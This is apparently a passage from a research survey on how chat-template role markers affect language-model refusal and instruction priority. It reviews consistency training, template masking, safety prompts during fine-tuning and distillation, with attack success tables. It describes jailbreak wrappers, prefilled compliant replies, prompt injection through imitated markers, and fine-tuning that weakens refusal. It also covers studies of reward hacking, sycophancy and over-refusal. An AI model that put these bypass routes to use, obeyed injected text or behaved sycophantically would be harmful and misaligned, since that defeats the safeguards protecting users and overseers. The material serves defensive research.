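*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents instructions and user text. Among the layers tested, the difference was largest at layer 8 and shrank in later layers. The two sets of text came from different sources, so some of the difference may reflect their content rather than their roles.

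Together with the earlier results, these findings suggest that current models may rely on role markers too much when deciding whether to refuse and too little when deciding which text to obey. Llama-3 refused far less often without its markers, although the requests were no less harmful. When choosing which text to obey, models often go by wording, style or position instead of markers. The evidence comes from different models, so it doesn't show that any one of them has both faults.

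### Refusing by content and obeying by source

Refusal and authority need different treatment when role markers change. In the table below, "imitated markers" means ordinary text that looks like role markers for a higher-ranked source than the one it came from.

| What the model receives | Markers intact | Markers missing | Markers imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request from a user | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
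| A harmless request from a user | Answer | Answer | Answer, but give the user no extra authority |
| A document to summarise that contains a harmless instruction | Summarise it without obeying the instruction | Summarise it if the task is clear, and take no action that only the document asks for | Summarise it without obeying the instruction |
| A document to summarise that contains a harmful instruction | Summarise it safely without obeying the instruction | Don't obey the instruction | Don't obey the instruction |
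| A rule to discuss only cooking | Follow it over the user's wishes if it is in the system message | Treat it as an ordinary request | Treat it as coming from whoever supplied the text |

The first row is the same in every column because a harmful request remains harmful whatever surrounds it. The system message can impose the cooking rule on the user, but the same words lose that authority without a genuine marker. A model can therefore ignore format when judging whether a request is harmful and still depend on format when determining whose instructions to follow. Some refusals require both judgments. For example, the policy in Guo and colleagues' safety test changes what the model should refuse, so the model has to distinguish a genuine system message from an imitation.

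Training examples teach a model to use role markers when the right reply changes with the markers, and to ignore them when it doesn't. Wang and colleagues did the first by swapping the contents of two messages and changing the target reply to match. Shayegani and colleagues did the second by swapping the markers around a request and keeping the same kind of reply.

Training refusals on unmarked prompts should do little damage to a model's ability to tell which source has authority, since a single request has no other source to compete with. Training on another model's template is riskier. If the template marks turns with ordinary words such as "User" and "Assistant", the model may start to respect those words inside a document, where StruQ trains models to ignore them. The two kinds of training are compatible if the model learns that genuine markers take priority wherever they exist, but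 it needs examples of both kinds to learn this.

Training with swapped roles carries the most risk because of the harmless examples. A model should refuse harmful requests under any marker, but following harmless instructions under any marker would be a serious mistake if it extended to tool output, because that is how prompt injection works. Shayegani and colleagues swapped only the user and assistant roles, so the danger is less direct. The harmless examples are still needed to prevent over-refusal, but adding examples in which the roles conflict and the right reply depends on the markers might reduce the risk.

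None of these studies measures how much damage such swaps do. Shayegani and colleagues' main results cover refusals and answer quality, but not conflicts between roles. Wang and colleagues tested swaps that strengthen roles, but not swaps that might weaken them. Researchers could measure the damage fairly simply by running Zverev and colleagues' separation test, or conflict tests like Guo and colleagues', before and after the training.

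### Enforcing the template on the server

A company that hosts a model can avoid many format problems without retraining it. Its server can accept messages as a list, apply the canonical template and remove reserved tokens from users' text. Users then can't delete a marker, misspell one or switch to another model's template. They may still be able to swap roles or write the start of a reply, depending on the interface. Hosted interfaces that accept a raw string allow all of these changes.

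The server also has to give each piece of text the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because models learn to give more weight to text under a privileged marker. A server that puts a web page in the user's turn gives the page the user's authority, and training the model to separate roles better would make that mistake more harmful.

Even a correct template can't stop a document from imitating a marker in ordinary text or sounding like the user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful, but says they don't create a hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training can't guarantee one either unless the system keeps an unforgeable record, outside the token sequence, of where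 text came from. Software can then check the source before it allows an action, regardless of the model's output.

Separating instructions from data leaves some risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model can ignore every instruction in a document and still copy a false value from it into a tool call.

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the format of its input. The developer can publish the right template but can't make anyone use it. Some templates also lack a role that a method needs. Gemma 2, for example, has no system role, so Wang and colleagues added one before training. The developer's lack of control may matter more when a defence relies on role markers. Chen and colleagues warn that their SecAlign models need exactly the prompt format used in training, and that performance may otherwise drop unpredictably. Refusals that work without the template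 are therefore most valuable in open-weight models, because the training stays in the weights even when someone else chooses the format.

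## Penalising dependence on format directly, 2025–2026

Format augmentation changes a model's training examples and leaves the form of the loss alone. Researchers can also add a term to the loss that grows when the model responds differently to the same request in two formats. They call this consistency training, and the added term is a consistency penalty. For chat templates, its general form is

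L = L_task + λ · D(p(· | T₀(x)), p(· | T(x)))

L_task is the ordinary loss on examples in the canonical template T₀. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. D measures how much the model's probabilities for different replies change between T₀ and another template T, and it is zero if they are identical. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. Training averages over requests and, as with augmentation, covers only the templates the developer has chosen.

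### A penalty on two outcomes

Suppose the model can only refuse or comply. It refuses with probability p in the canonical template and q in the other one. With KL divergence as D, the penalty is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The ordinary loss could not separate the earlier models A and B, which differed only outside the canonical template. If both refuse 99% of the time in the canonical template, the penalty does separate them:

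| Refusals in T₀ | Refusals in T | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% (model B) | 4.50 |
| 99% | 40% | 0.86 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.07 |
| 99% | 99% (model A) | 0 |

If z is the model's log-odds of refusing in T, and p stays fixed, the derivative of the penalty with respect to z is q − p. Training therefore raises q when it is below p, lowers it when it is above, and stops changing it when the two are equal. For augmentation with a fixed refusal, the derivative is q − 1, so training always raises q.

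That difference can make the penalty harmful. Mistral, for example, was safer in Vicuna's template than in its own, so a penalty that used its own (canonical) template as the reference would raise its ASR in Vicuna's template towards the higher canonical ASR. If the reference isn't fixed, the model can also reduce the penalty by refusing less in the canonical template, and only L_task counteracts that.

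### Fixed answers and the model's own answers

In practice, developers usually take the reference from a frozen copy of the model, made before this training begins. Call its probabilities p₀. The KL penalty then splits into two sums over possible replies y:

−Σ p₀(y | T₀(x)) log p(y | T(x)) + Σ p₀(y | T₀(x)) log p₀(y | T₀(x))

The second sum doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so minimising the penalty means raising the probability, in T, of replies that the frozen model would give in T₀. A developer can do this by sampling the frozen model's reply to a request in the canonical template, T₀, and fine-tuning the model to give the same reply in T. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) formulates output-level consistency training this way, with one input as the reference and the sampled reply as the target for the other inputs.

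This kind of consistency training is format augmentation with different target answers. Augmentation uses one pre-chosen answer to each request in every format, while consistency training uses the answers the model already gives. That may protect canonical behaviour better, because the targets match the model's current style and ability. It also covers harmless requests without anyone writing answers to them, whereas Shayegani and colleagues' paired loss requires written answers.

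A drawback of consistency training is that the model's mistakes become targets too. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 open models, each fine-tuned to show a particular fault. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of the sycophancy runs. The researchers expect consistency training to suppress faults that are unstable when the prompt changes and to reinforce stable ones.

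Their results don't cover refusals in different templates, and much of the reduction in unstable faults came simply from fine-tuning on the models' own outputs. But the warning still applies to refusals. If the model answers a harmful request in its canonical template, training on that reply would teach it to answer the request in every template, so the developer needs to filter the sampled replies first.

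### Matching outputs and matching activations

In October 2025, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied consistency training to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They paired each clean prompt with a wrapped version that added misleading text to the same request, and tried two kinds of consistency.

The output-level method is the sampling procedure above, which they took from earlier work by Chua and colleagues on biased reasoning. The model answers the clean prompt, then trains for one epoch to give that answer to the wrapped prompt.

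The activation-level method, which is new in their paper, ignores the reply. It makes the model's activations on the wrapped prompt resemble those on the clean one:

average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(wrapped) − hₜ,ₗ⁰(clean)‖²

Here h is the activation at token t and layer l, and the superscript 0 marks the frozen initial model. Before training, the researchers tested the idea by copying clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed wrapped prompts. The model then avoided sycophantic answers 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Training on every token position made the model behave erratically, so they matched activations only at the final tokens that both prompts share.

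For jailbreaks, they wrapped HarmBench requests in role-play scenarios, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates on jailbroken requests, and the last two are the shares of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

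| Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output-level | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation-level | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Fixed answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Output-level training was much better at stopping jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The data probably caused this more than the method did. After filtering, every training example paired a harmful request with a refusal, so nothing in the training penalised a model for refusing any request with a suspicious wrapper. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would help. They also chose each model by a combined safety and helpfulness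 score, and some milder settings reduced helpfulness less.

The share of WildJailbreak requests that the four Gemma models answered fell by only 3 to 8 points after output-level training. This training was less effective on Gemma 3 4B, where the ClearHarm ASR fell from 88.8% to 33.7%. The activation-level method barely affected responses to harmless requests on any Gemma model. It worked well on the two Gemma 2 models but poorly on the two Gemma 3 models, where the ClearHarm ASR remained at 72.4% and 56.3%.

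The last row of the table is the study's closest equivalent to augmentation with fixed answers, and it gives only mixed support to the idea that a model's own answers protect its behaviour. On Gemini, the older model's answers preserved helpfulness better. Gemma 3 27B stayed more helpful with its own answers, responding to 89.4% of the WildJailbreak requests, against 69.9% with fixed answers. The sycophancy experiments favour the model's own answers more strongly. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only to 89.1% after training on its own. This may only be a reason to avoid answers from a bad model.

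All these wrappers are wording inside the user's message, so the study doesn't show that refusal survives a changed chat template. It does make it plausible that the output-level method would help, because the method works the same way however the two prompts differ.

The activation-level method is harder to apply to template changes. When a wrapper changes only the wording, both prompts end with the canonical template's closing markers, so the method matches activations on those markers too. Leong and colleagues think the model gathers its judgement of harm at these tokens. Training their activations to stay the same when the wording changes might leave refusal as dependent on the markers as before. If the template itself changes or disappears, the two prompts may have almost no closing text in common, and the developer would have to match activations on the tokens of the request instead.

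In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) came closer to a format change, though they left the role markers intact throughout. They aligned whatever text the two prompts share and added attention weights and the hidden states of the model's feed-forward layers as internal targets. One test used harmful requests followed by an assistant turn that already began with words of compliance, which is one of the moved message parts that format augmentation can cover. After output-level training, such openings no longer increased compliance on harmful prompts, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT. The three methods that match internal states gave almost no training signal here, which makes sense because text at the start of the reply can't change the activations of the prompt before it.

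### Blinding a reasoning model to its template

In *DeShortcut-Align* (September 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues penalised dependence on the chat template itself. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and argued that safety training teaches these models two shortcuts. The formatting shortcut is to refuse because of the template that surrounds safety examples, and the lexical shortcut is to refuse because of words such as "exploit", even in harmless requests. "Formatting" here means role markers, control tokens and a system prompt that describes the reasoning layout, not wording wrapped around a request. The study therefore bears directly on chat templates, but it tests only their removal.

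During one reinforcement learning run, the gap in safety between prompts with and without the template widened for about 40 steps, then narrowed while refusals of harmless requests kept rising. After about 100 steps, nearly every response earned full reward, which left the model little to learn from. The researchers interpreted this as the model shifting from the formatting shortcut to the lexical one.

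To counter the formatting shortcut, they run each harmful example through the model twice. One pass is normal. In the other, an attention mask stops the model from reading the template tokens, including the assistant's marker and the token that opens the reasoning. The supervised loss is

L = −log p(y | X) + α · [−log p(y | X′)]

where X is the formatted prompt, X′ is the same prompt with the template hidden, y is a safe reply from the training data and α is 0.5. The second term starts in the third of five epochs.

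This loss uses the same fixed answer in both terms and does not compare two distributions, so it is format augmentation with one extra format at half weight, although Liu and colleagues call it consistency regularisation. Their reinforcement learning version is closer to the general penalty. The model replies to the normal prompt, a judge (GPT-4o) scores the reply, and the model is trained to give the same reply with the template hidden only if the score is above 0.8. This filter keeps the model from copying mistakes that the judge can recognise. A cap on the penalty keeps it from overwhelming the main objective.

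The researchers built separate training data to address the lexical shortcut. They masked the tokens (words or word fragments) of a harmful request one at a time and measured how much the probability of refusal changed, averaging over three layouts, including one with no template. They then gave up to 15 of the most influential tokens to GPT-4o, which wrote a harmless request containing all of them. For example, a request for insider trading tips became one about presenting economic research. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a helpful answer to the harmless request. Supervised training used 1,000 harmful requests and 627 of these harmless ones, while reinforcement learning used only about 500 to 600 prompts in total.

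### Results with and without the template

Liu and colleagues trained 7B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3-4B, then tested them on three sets of harmful requests with Llama Guard as the judge. They report the share of attacks each model withstood, converted here to average ASRs in the table below. The table covers the 7B model, for which they tested the penalty and the harmless data separately. "RL" is reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt. "Reasoning" is the average score on four mathematics, coding and knowledge tests.

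| 7B model | ASR with template | ASR without | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 53.6% | 54.8% | 1.7% | 67.7 |
| Supervised | 9.8% | 22.6% | 48.7% | 62.1 |
| Supervised + penalty | 8.9% | 13.8% | 48.0% | 60.7 |
| Supervised + harmless data | 14.1% | 28.5% | 28.0% | 63.2 |
| Supervised + both | 13.9% | 17.5% | 33.7% | 62.8 |
| RL | 0.1% | 6.6% | 74.3% | 63.9 |
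| RL + penalty | 0.7% | 3.4% | 70.0% | 63.0 |
| RL + harmless data | 1.6% | 14.5% | 28.7% | 65.1 |
| RL + both | 2.9% | 6.6% | 31.0% | 65.8 |

With or without the harmless data, the penalty cuts the ASR on prompts with no template by a third to just over half and changes the canonical ASR by less than 1.5 points. The harmless data sharply reduces over-refusal but also makes the model comply with harmful requests more often, especially when the template is missing.

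The paper's headline claim is that the full method reduces the loss of safety without a template by up to 72%. That figure comes from supervised training of the 7B model, where the format gap fell from 12.8 points to 3.6. Only 5.2 points of that reduction came from fewer harmful responses without the template, while the other 4.1 came from more harmful responses with it. In reinforcement learning, the full method left the 7B model's ASR without a template unchanged, and the gap narrowed only because ASR with the canonical template rose. In return, the model refuses 31% of the harmless test requests instead of 74%.

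The full method had the same pattern of effects on the larger and smaller models. After reinforcement learning, it lowered the ASR without a template from 12.1% to 8.7% for the 14B model and from 13.9% to 7.1% for Qwen3-4B. After supervised training, it raised that rate from 12.2% to 15.3% and from 21.0% to 24.8%, respectively. The canonical ASR rose in all six comparisons. The clearest result is on a separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers trained with three random seeds. Its average ASR without a template fell from 38.5% to 26.7%, while its canonical ASR was nearly unchanged (14.7% and 14.8%).

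The full method preserved utility fairly well. It scored higher on reasoning than plain reinforcement learning on all three main models, although the 7B and 4B models still scored below their levels before safety training. Raising the penalty's weight in reinforcement learning from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 7B model's ASR without a template to about 3%, but also lowered its mathematics score from 92.4 to 88.6. None of the tests measures how well the model follows instructions or whether it still ranks system text above user text, which hiding role markers might affect.

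Llama Guard is a weak point in the evaluation. On 150 responses from a model without this safety training, its labels matched those of human experts only 77% of the time, and it overestimated the rate of harmful responses by about ten percentage points. Agreement was nearly perfect on the retrained model, but almost all of those responses were safe. The researchers don't report a check for broken output on prompts without a template.

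One of their examples shows why such a check would be useful. When a request for fake shop reviews was given without a template, the retrained model began its reasoning by continuing the user's request with a sentence about making the reviews convincing. It then considered how to respond, and refused. It seems to have started by extending the document, as models often do with unmarked prompts, and then recovered.

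The tests show that refusal can become less dependent on having a template. The template tokens were hidden during training and deleted during testing, so the test format was similar but not identical to what the model had seen. The tests did not cover other models' templates, misspelt markers or swapped roles, so robustness to those is only plausible. Liu and colleagues also tested three automated jailbreak methods, and the share of attacks that failed rose from 92.7% to 97.7% after reinforcement learning. However, those attacks change the wording of a request, not the template.

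In supervised training, the penalty applies only to harmful examples, so the model could learn to refuse whenever the template is missing. The paper reports one over-refusal figure per benchmark and none for harmless requests without a template.

### The penalty against plain augmentation

Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare their penalty with ordinary augmentation on the same altered templates. For Liu and colleagues, the natural baseline would be the same safety examples with the template deleted. Their supervised loss already has the form of augmentation, so this comparison would show whether hiding tokens with an attention mask works better than leaving them out.

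In the closest controlled comparison, the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four models on ordinary tasks, with several phrasings of each instruction. Simply mixing the phrasings gave the highest accuracy. A consistency penalty made the models' outputs agree on the training distribution, but the benefit did not carry over to the test tasks. If the same holds for chat templates, a penalty would not be an easy way to get refusals in held-out formats.

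Sadrieh also found a weakness in plain mixing. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the value in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total update. Resolving these conflicts when combining the updates nearly halved the variation between phrasings on fully fine-tuned models. Developers could try this when training refusals in several templates, though Sadrieh did not test this in the thesis.

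A penalty adds a modest amount of computation. Neither safety study compares this with augmentation, but their methods allow a rough estimate. Adding one altered format means processing each example about twice, whether the second version is an augmented copy or a penalty term. Output-level consistency also requires sampling one reply per request, but this replaces writing answers. Activation matching requires a pass over the clean prompt and access to the model's internals. Gautam and colleagues use LoRA and switch the adapter off for the clean pass, so they don't need to store a second model. In reinforcement learning, the model already generates replies, so scoring them again with the template hidden probably adds little computation.

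Liu and colleagues' harmless data takes more work to prepare. Finding the influential words in a 100-token request takes about 300 passes through the model, and two other models then write the new request and its answer. People still have to choose the altered formats and decide which canonical answers are good enough to copy.

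## Whether refusal survives later fine-tuning in another format

People who download a chat model often fine-tune it for their own tasks, and this tends to weaken refusal even when their data contains nothing harmful. A model trained to refuse in many formats could lose that ability in the same way. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (February 2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues found that refusal usually weakened most when people fine-tuned a model and then used it under the same template.

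### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Some of their templates had no role markers, while others kept the model's own markers and changed the text inside them. One template added a safety prompt, a system message that tells the model to be helpful but to avoid harmful content. They tested the models on DirectHarm4, their set of 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

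The table compares minimal templates with and without the safety prompt. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then the ASR on DirectHarm4.

| Safety prompt | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.39% / 11.00% | 51.25% / 77.25% | 72.71% / 22.75% |
| In fine-tuning and in use | 33.51% / 18.08% | 51.86% / 48.00% | 73.09% / 27.00% |
| In fine-tuning only | 31.59% / 6.83% | 49.73% / 74.00% | 70.96% / 36.25% |
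| In use only | 30.00% / 1.08% | 51.55% / 19.00% | 72.40% / 4.50% |
| In use, with no fine-tuning | 6.52% / 0.00% | 28.13% / 4.50% | 69.45% / 0.75% |

The researchers recommend the strategy in the fourth row, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" (PTST). It leaves the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adds it when the model is deployed. PTST didn't fully restore the original refusals, as the last row shows, but it had by far the lowest ASR of the four options for fine-tuned models and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Stopping training early was a worse compromise because accuracy and ASR generally rose together under a single template.

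The safety prompt can't explain this by itself, since Llama-2 was less safe when the prompt was used during both fine-tuning and testing than when it was used during neither. One possible reason is that fine-tuning with the prompt puts it before thousands of ordinary helpful answers, so the model learns to treat it as a routine preamble. That would fit the researchers' finding that refusal still weakened noticeably when they fine-tuned with one safety prompt and then used a different one. They say their understanding of why PTST works is limited.

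A training loss doesn't constrain behaviour in formats outside the training set, and PTST makes use of this limit. The limit is a weakness when a model is trained on refusals, but when the fine-tuning data is benign, it can leave existing refusals intact in formats the fine-tuning didn't use.

Using different templates for fine-tuning and testing doesn't always protect refusals, however. When GPT-3.5 was used without a safety prompt, fine-tuning it without one gave the lowest ASR of the three options tested. Changing the template can also remove most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored 33.08% on GSM8K when the researchers trained and tested it in an Alpaca layout inside its own markers, but only 21.76% when they replaced that layout with the safety prompt for testing. Before fine-tuning, it scored 20.32% in the minimal template.

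Results on other tasks mostly went in the same direction, though the size of the effect varied. After fine-tuning on 600,000 general reasoning examples from OpenOrca, Llama-2's ASR was 36.25% with no safety prompt, 21.50% with the prompt during both fine-tuning and testing, and 2.50% under PTST. These figures come from a single run. Fine-tuning on medical conversations from ChatDoctor did much less damage, and without a safety prompt the ASR on DirectHarm4 fell from 4.50% to 3.05%.

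### Adding refusals to the later training

Lyu and colleagues also mixed 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses into the GSM8K data, using the same template for both. The table shows Llama-2's ASR on DirectHarm4 without and with these refusals. All three templates keep Llama's role markers.

| Fine-tuned with | Used with minimal template | Used with Alpaca layout | Used with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
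| Minimal template | 11.00% → 0.25% | 20.50% → 3.50% | 1.83% → 0.75% |
| Alpaca layout | 8.08% → 2.75% | 46.42% → 1.25% | 2.00% → 0.75% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% → 1.50% | 18.92% → 0.00% | 15.75% → 2.50% |

Adding refusal examples in one template helped under all three, including the two that the fine-tuning didn't use. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but the test is mild. The original model already refused most of these requests under all three templates, so the added examples only had to preserve that behavior. The templates also differ in wording, not in role markers.

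The refusals transferred less well to an unfamiliar kind of request. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that begin like GSM8K problems and end with a harmful request. With refusals in the training data and the same template throughout, the fine-tuned models complied with 12 to 14 of these, compared with 0 to 4 for the original model. Under PTST, they complied with 4 after fine-tuning in the minimal template and 1 after fine-tuning in the Alpaca layout. All 100 prompts ask for much the same harmful thing, so the sample is narrow, but PTST clearly gave protection that the refusals had not.

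In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) matched the refusals more closely to the later training by having a language model rewrite refusal examples in the format and style of the user's task data. They tested this mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with datasets they had altered to weaken refusal. In one test, where the task data mixed three layouts, the attack success rate was 7.50% without refusal examples, 27.88% with examples in a standard layout and 0% with the rewritten ones. Matching the format and style therefore seems to matter, and generic refusals may not protect a model at all.

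The rewritten refusals typically made the model refuse more harmless questions than other refusal data did, although it still refused fewer than the original model. Writing them also requires knowing the format of the later training in advance. Eiras and colleagues knew it because they were designing a defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. A developer who publishes open weights doesn't, and would have to hope that refusals in many formats cover whatever comes later.

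A company that controls both training and use can also tie refusal to a format on purpose. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BackdoorAlign, a method in which the company puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before a few refusal examples and adds them to the customer's fine-tuning data. When the model is in use, the company's server adds the same prefix to every prompt. According to the survey, 11 such examples bring safety back to nearly its original level. Because the method depends on the prefix, it offers little protection when people run the model without it.

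### Distilling students in chat and plain formats

In September 2026, Budathoki and colleagues examined the same problem in distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Their loss is

L = ½ · [−log q(y | x)] + ½ · D(p, q)

where q gives the student's probabilities, p gives the teacher's, y is a written answer from the dataset and D is KL divergence. Half the loss is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the other half pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

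The students were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a teacher of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the same family. All three students could already refuse. The researchers trained them with LoRA for eight epochs on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and added no refusal data. They formatted the examples either in the student's own chat template or in a plain format. They describe the plain format as raw text, but their sample prompt has the Alpaca layout. They tested every student in its canonical template.

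Here are the attack success rates (ASRs) on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and on HarmBench. Utility is the average ROUGE-L score over four instruction-following datasets.

| Student | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, before distillation | 26.72% | 12.18% | 19.84 |
| LLaMA, plain format | 27.36% | 29.81% | 24.75 |
| LLaMA, chat format | 30.86% | 39.75% | 29.03 |
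| Gemma, before distillation | 16.04% | 11.56% | 22.35 |
| Gemma, plain format | 19.18% | 14.25% | 23.63 |
| Gemma, chat format | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.18 |
| Qwen, before distillation | 36.29% | 17.69% | 22.46 |
| Qwen, plain format | 34.93% | 17.81% | 23.96 |
| Qwen, chat format | 40.99% | 30.81% | 28.95 |

Chat-format distillation left every student less safe than plain-format distillation on both benchmarks. The difference was most striking for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where its ASR more than tripled after chat-format distillation but rose by only about three points after plain-format distillation. Plain-format distillation barely changed Qwen's refusals. This matches PTST, because training in one format and using another protected refusal.

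Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1B Llama model on Dolly several times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, its ASR on SORRY-Bench ranged from 73% to 82%. The 3.5-point gap between the two LLaMA students on SORRY-Bench is smaller than that spread, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Gemma's 32-point gap is much too large for seed variation to explain.

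The effect also occurs without distillation. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the 9B Gemma teacher on the same data, its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.05% to 46.36% in the chat format but only to 12.58% in the plain format. Distilling with two other measures of the difference between teacher and student also left chat-format students less safe.

The paper seems to mix fractions with percentages in its results for ordinary fine-tuning. It gives LLaMA's ASR after plain-format fine-tuning as 0.0096% on AdvBench and 0.04% on JailbreakBench. Those rates are impossible with 520 and 200 requests, since a single harmful response would produce a higher rate, even averaged over two runs. They make sense as fractions, since 0.0096 is 5 requests in 520, or about 1%, and 0.04 is 4%. Gemma's figures have the same problem, while Qwen's look like percentages. The paper reports that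 chat-format fine-tuning lowered LLaMA's AdvBench ASR from 2.98% to 0.04%, but if the second figure means 4%, the rate went up.

Gemma fine-tuned in the plain format also has two scores on SORRY-Bench, 28.71% in one table and 17.80% in another. The higher score matches LLaMA's after chat-format fine-tuning exactly, so it may be a copying error.

### What the utility score measures

Chat-format distillation gave all three students the larger gain in usefulness, as measured by ROUGE-L. But ROUGE-L partly measures similarity of wording, and a model trained on Dolly may just have learned to write answers like Dolly's. On the Vicuna questions, one of the four sets in the average, all three students scored lower than before after chat-format distillation (LLaMA fell from 24.19 to 22.96) and slightly higher after plain-format distillation.

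When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca's instructions, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 82.92% to 26.53%. They therefore avoided general instruction data in their main experiments, reasoning that nobody would fine-tune a chat model that already follows instructions well if doing so made it worse. Neither study shows how the distilled students would do on AlpacaEval, but a rise in ROUGE-L is weak evidence that they became more useful.

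The answers in the fine-tuning data may also damage refusal. Fraser and colleagues had their Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then fine-tuned it on those answers. The model lost far less of its refusal than it did when fine-tuned on the original answers. This suggests that new content or a new style in the answers causes most of the loss, and that the template affects where the loss appears.

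### The refusal direction after distillation

Budathoki and colleagues computed the refusal direction before and after distillation. They compared the two by cosine similarity, where 1 means no rotation, and measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests were along each model's own refusal direction.

| Student | Similarity, chat format | Similarity, plain format | Separation: before → chat / plain |
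|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.75 | 0.97 | 20.38 → 18.48 / 20.87 |
| Gemma | 0.53 | 0.99 | 368.78 → 175.60 / 355.76 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.99 | 118.45 → 83.21 / 110.69 |

Chat-format distillation rotated Gemma's and Qwen's refusal directions a long way (a cosine of 0.53 is about 58 degrees), while plain-format distillation hardly moved them (0.99 is about 8 degrees). Gemma's separation also fell by more than half. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports similar drift during instruction fine-tuning in all three models it tested, with the largest change early in training, often within the first epoch. This timing matches the sharp early rise in the chat-format LLaMA student's ASR.

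The researchers took their harmless requests from Dolly, which was also the training data, and measured the activations in the chat template, so only the chat-format students had trained on that kind of request in the format used for measurement. Some of the rotation could therefore reflect what the students learned about Dolly's questions rather than a change in how they represent harm. Harmless requests from another source would help to separate these two explanations.

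Small experiments on 40 harmful requests give some causal support. Removing the refusal direction from the chat-format students raised the ASR from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. LLaMA's fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of its 40 outputs became repetitive or off-topic, so this wasn't a gain in safety. Adding the original direction to the plain-format students lowered the ASR in all three families. The researchers didn't add the original direction back to the chat-format students, which would have tested whether its loss caused the damage.

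### Teacher and student formats

Budathoki and colleagues varied the teacher's format and the student's format separately for LLaMA and Gemma to find out which one caused the damage. The table shows Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench and LLaMA's on HarmBench, where the damage was greatest.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | LLaMA, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 19.18% | 29.81% |
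| Plain | Chat | 16.90% | 11.44% |
| Chat | Plain | 18.33% | 13.44% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.36% | 39.75% |

The researchers' results don't strongly support their conclusion that the student's format is the main cause. When the teacher used the plain format, Gemma was slightly safer after training in the chat format than in the plain one. Nearly all its damage appeared only when the teacher and student both used the chat format, and the researchers acknowledge that matched chat formats are the primary source.

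Even that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of ordinary fine-tuning. Without a teacher, chat-format training raised Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench to 53.18%. The loss from that same training makes up half the distillation loss, so a teacher in the plain format would have to cancel almost all of the harm. This is possible, but a difference in how the researchers configured or labelled the runs seems at least as likely.

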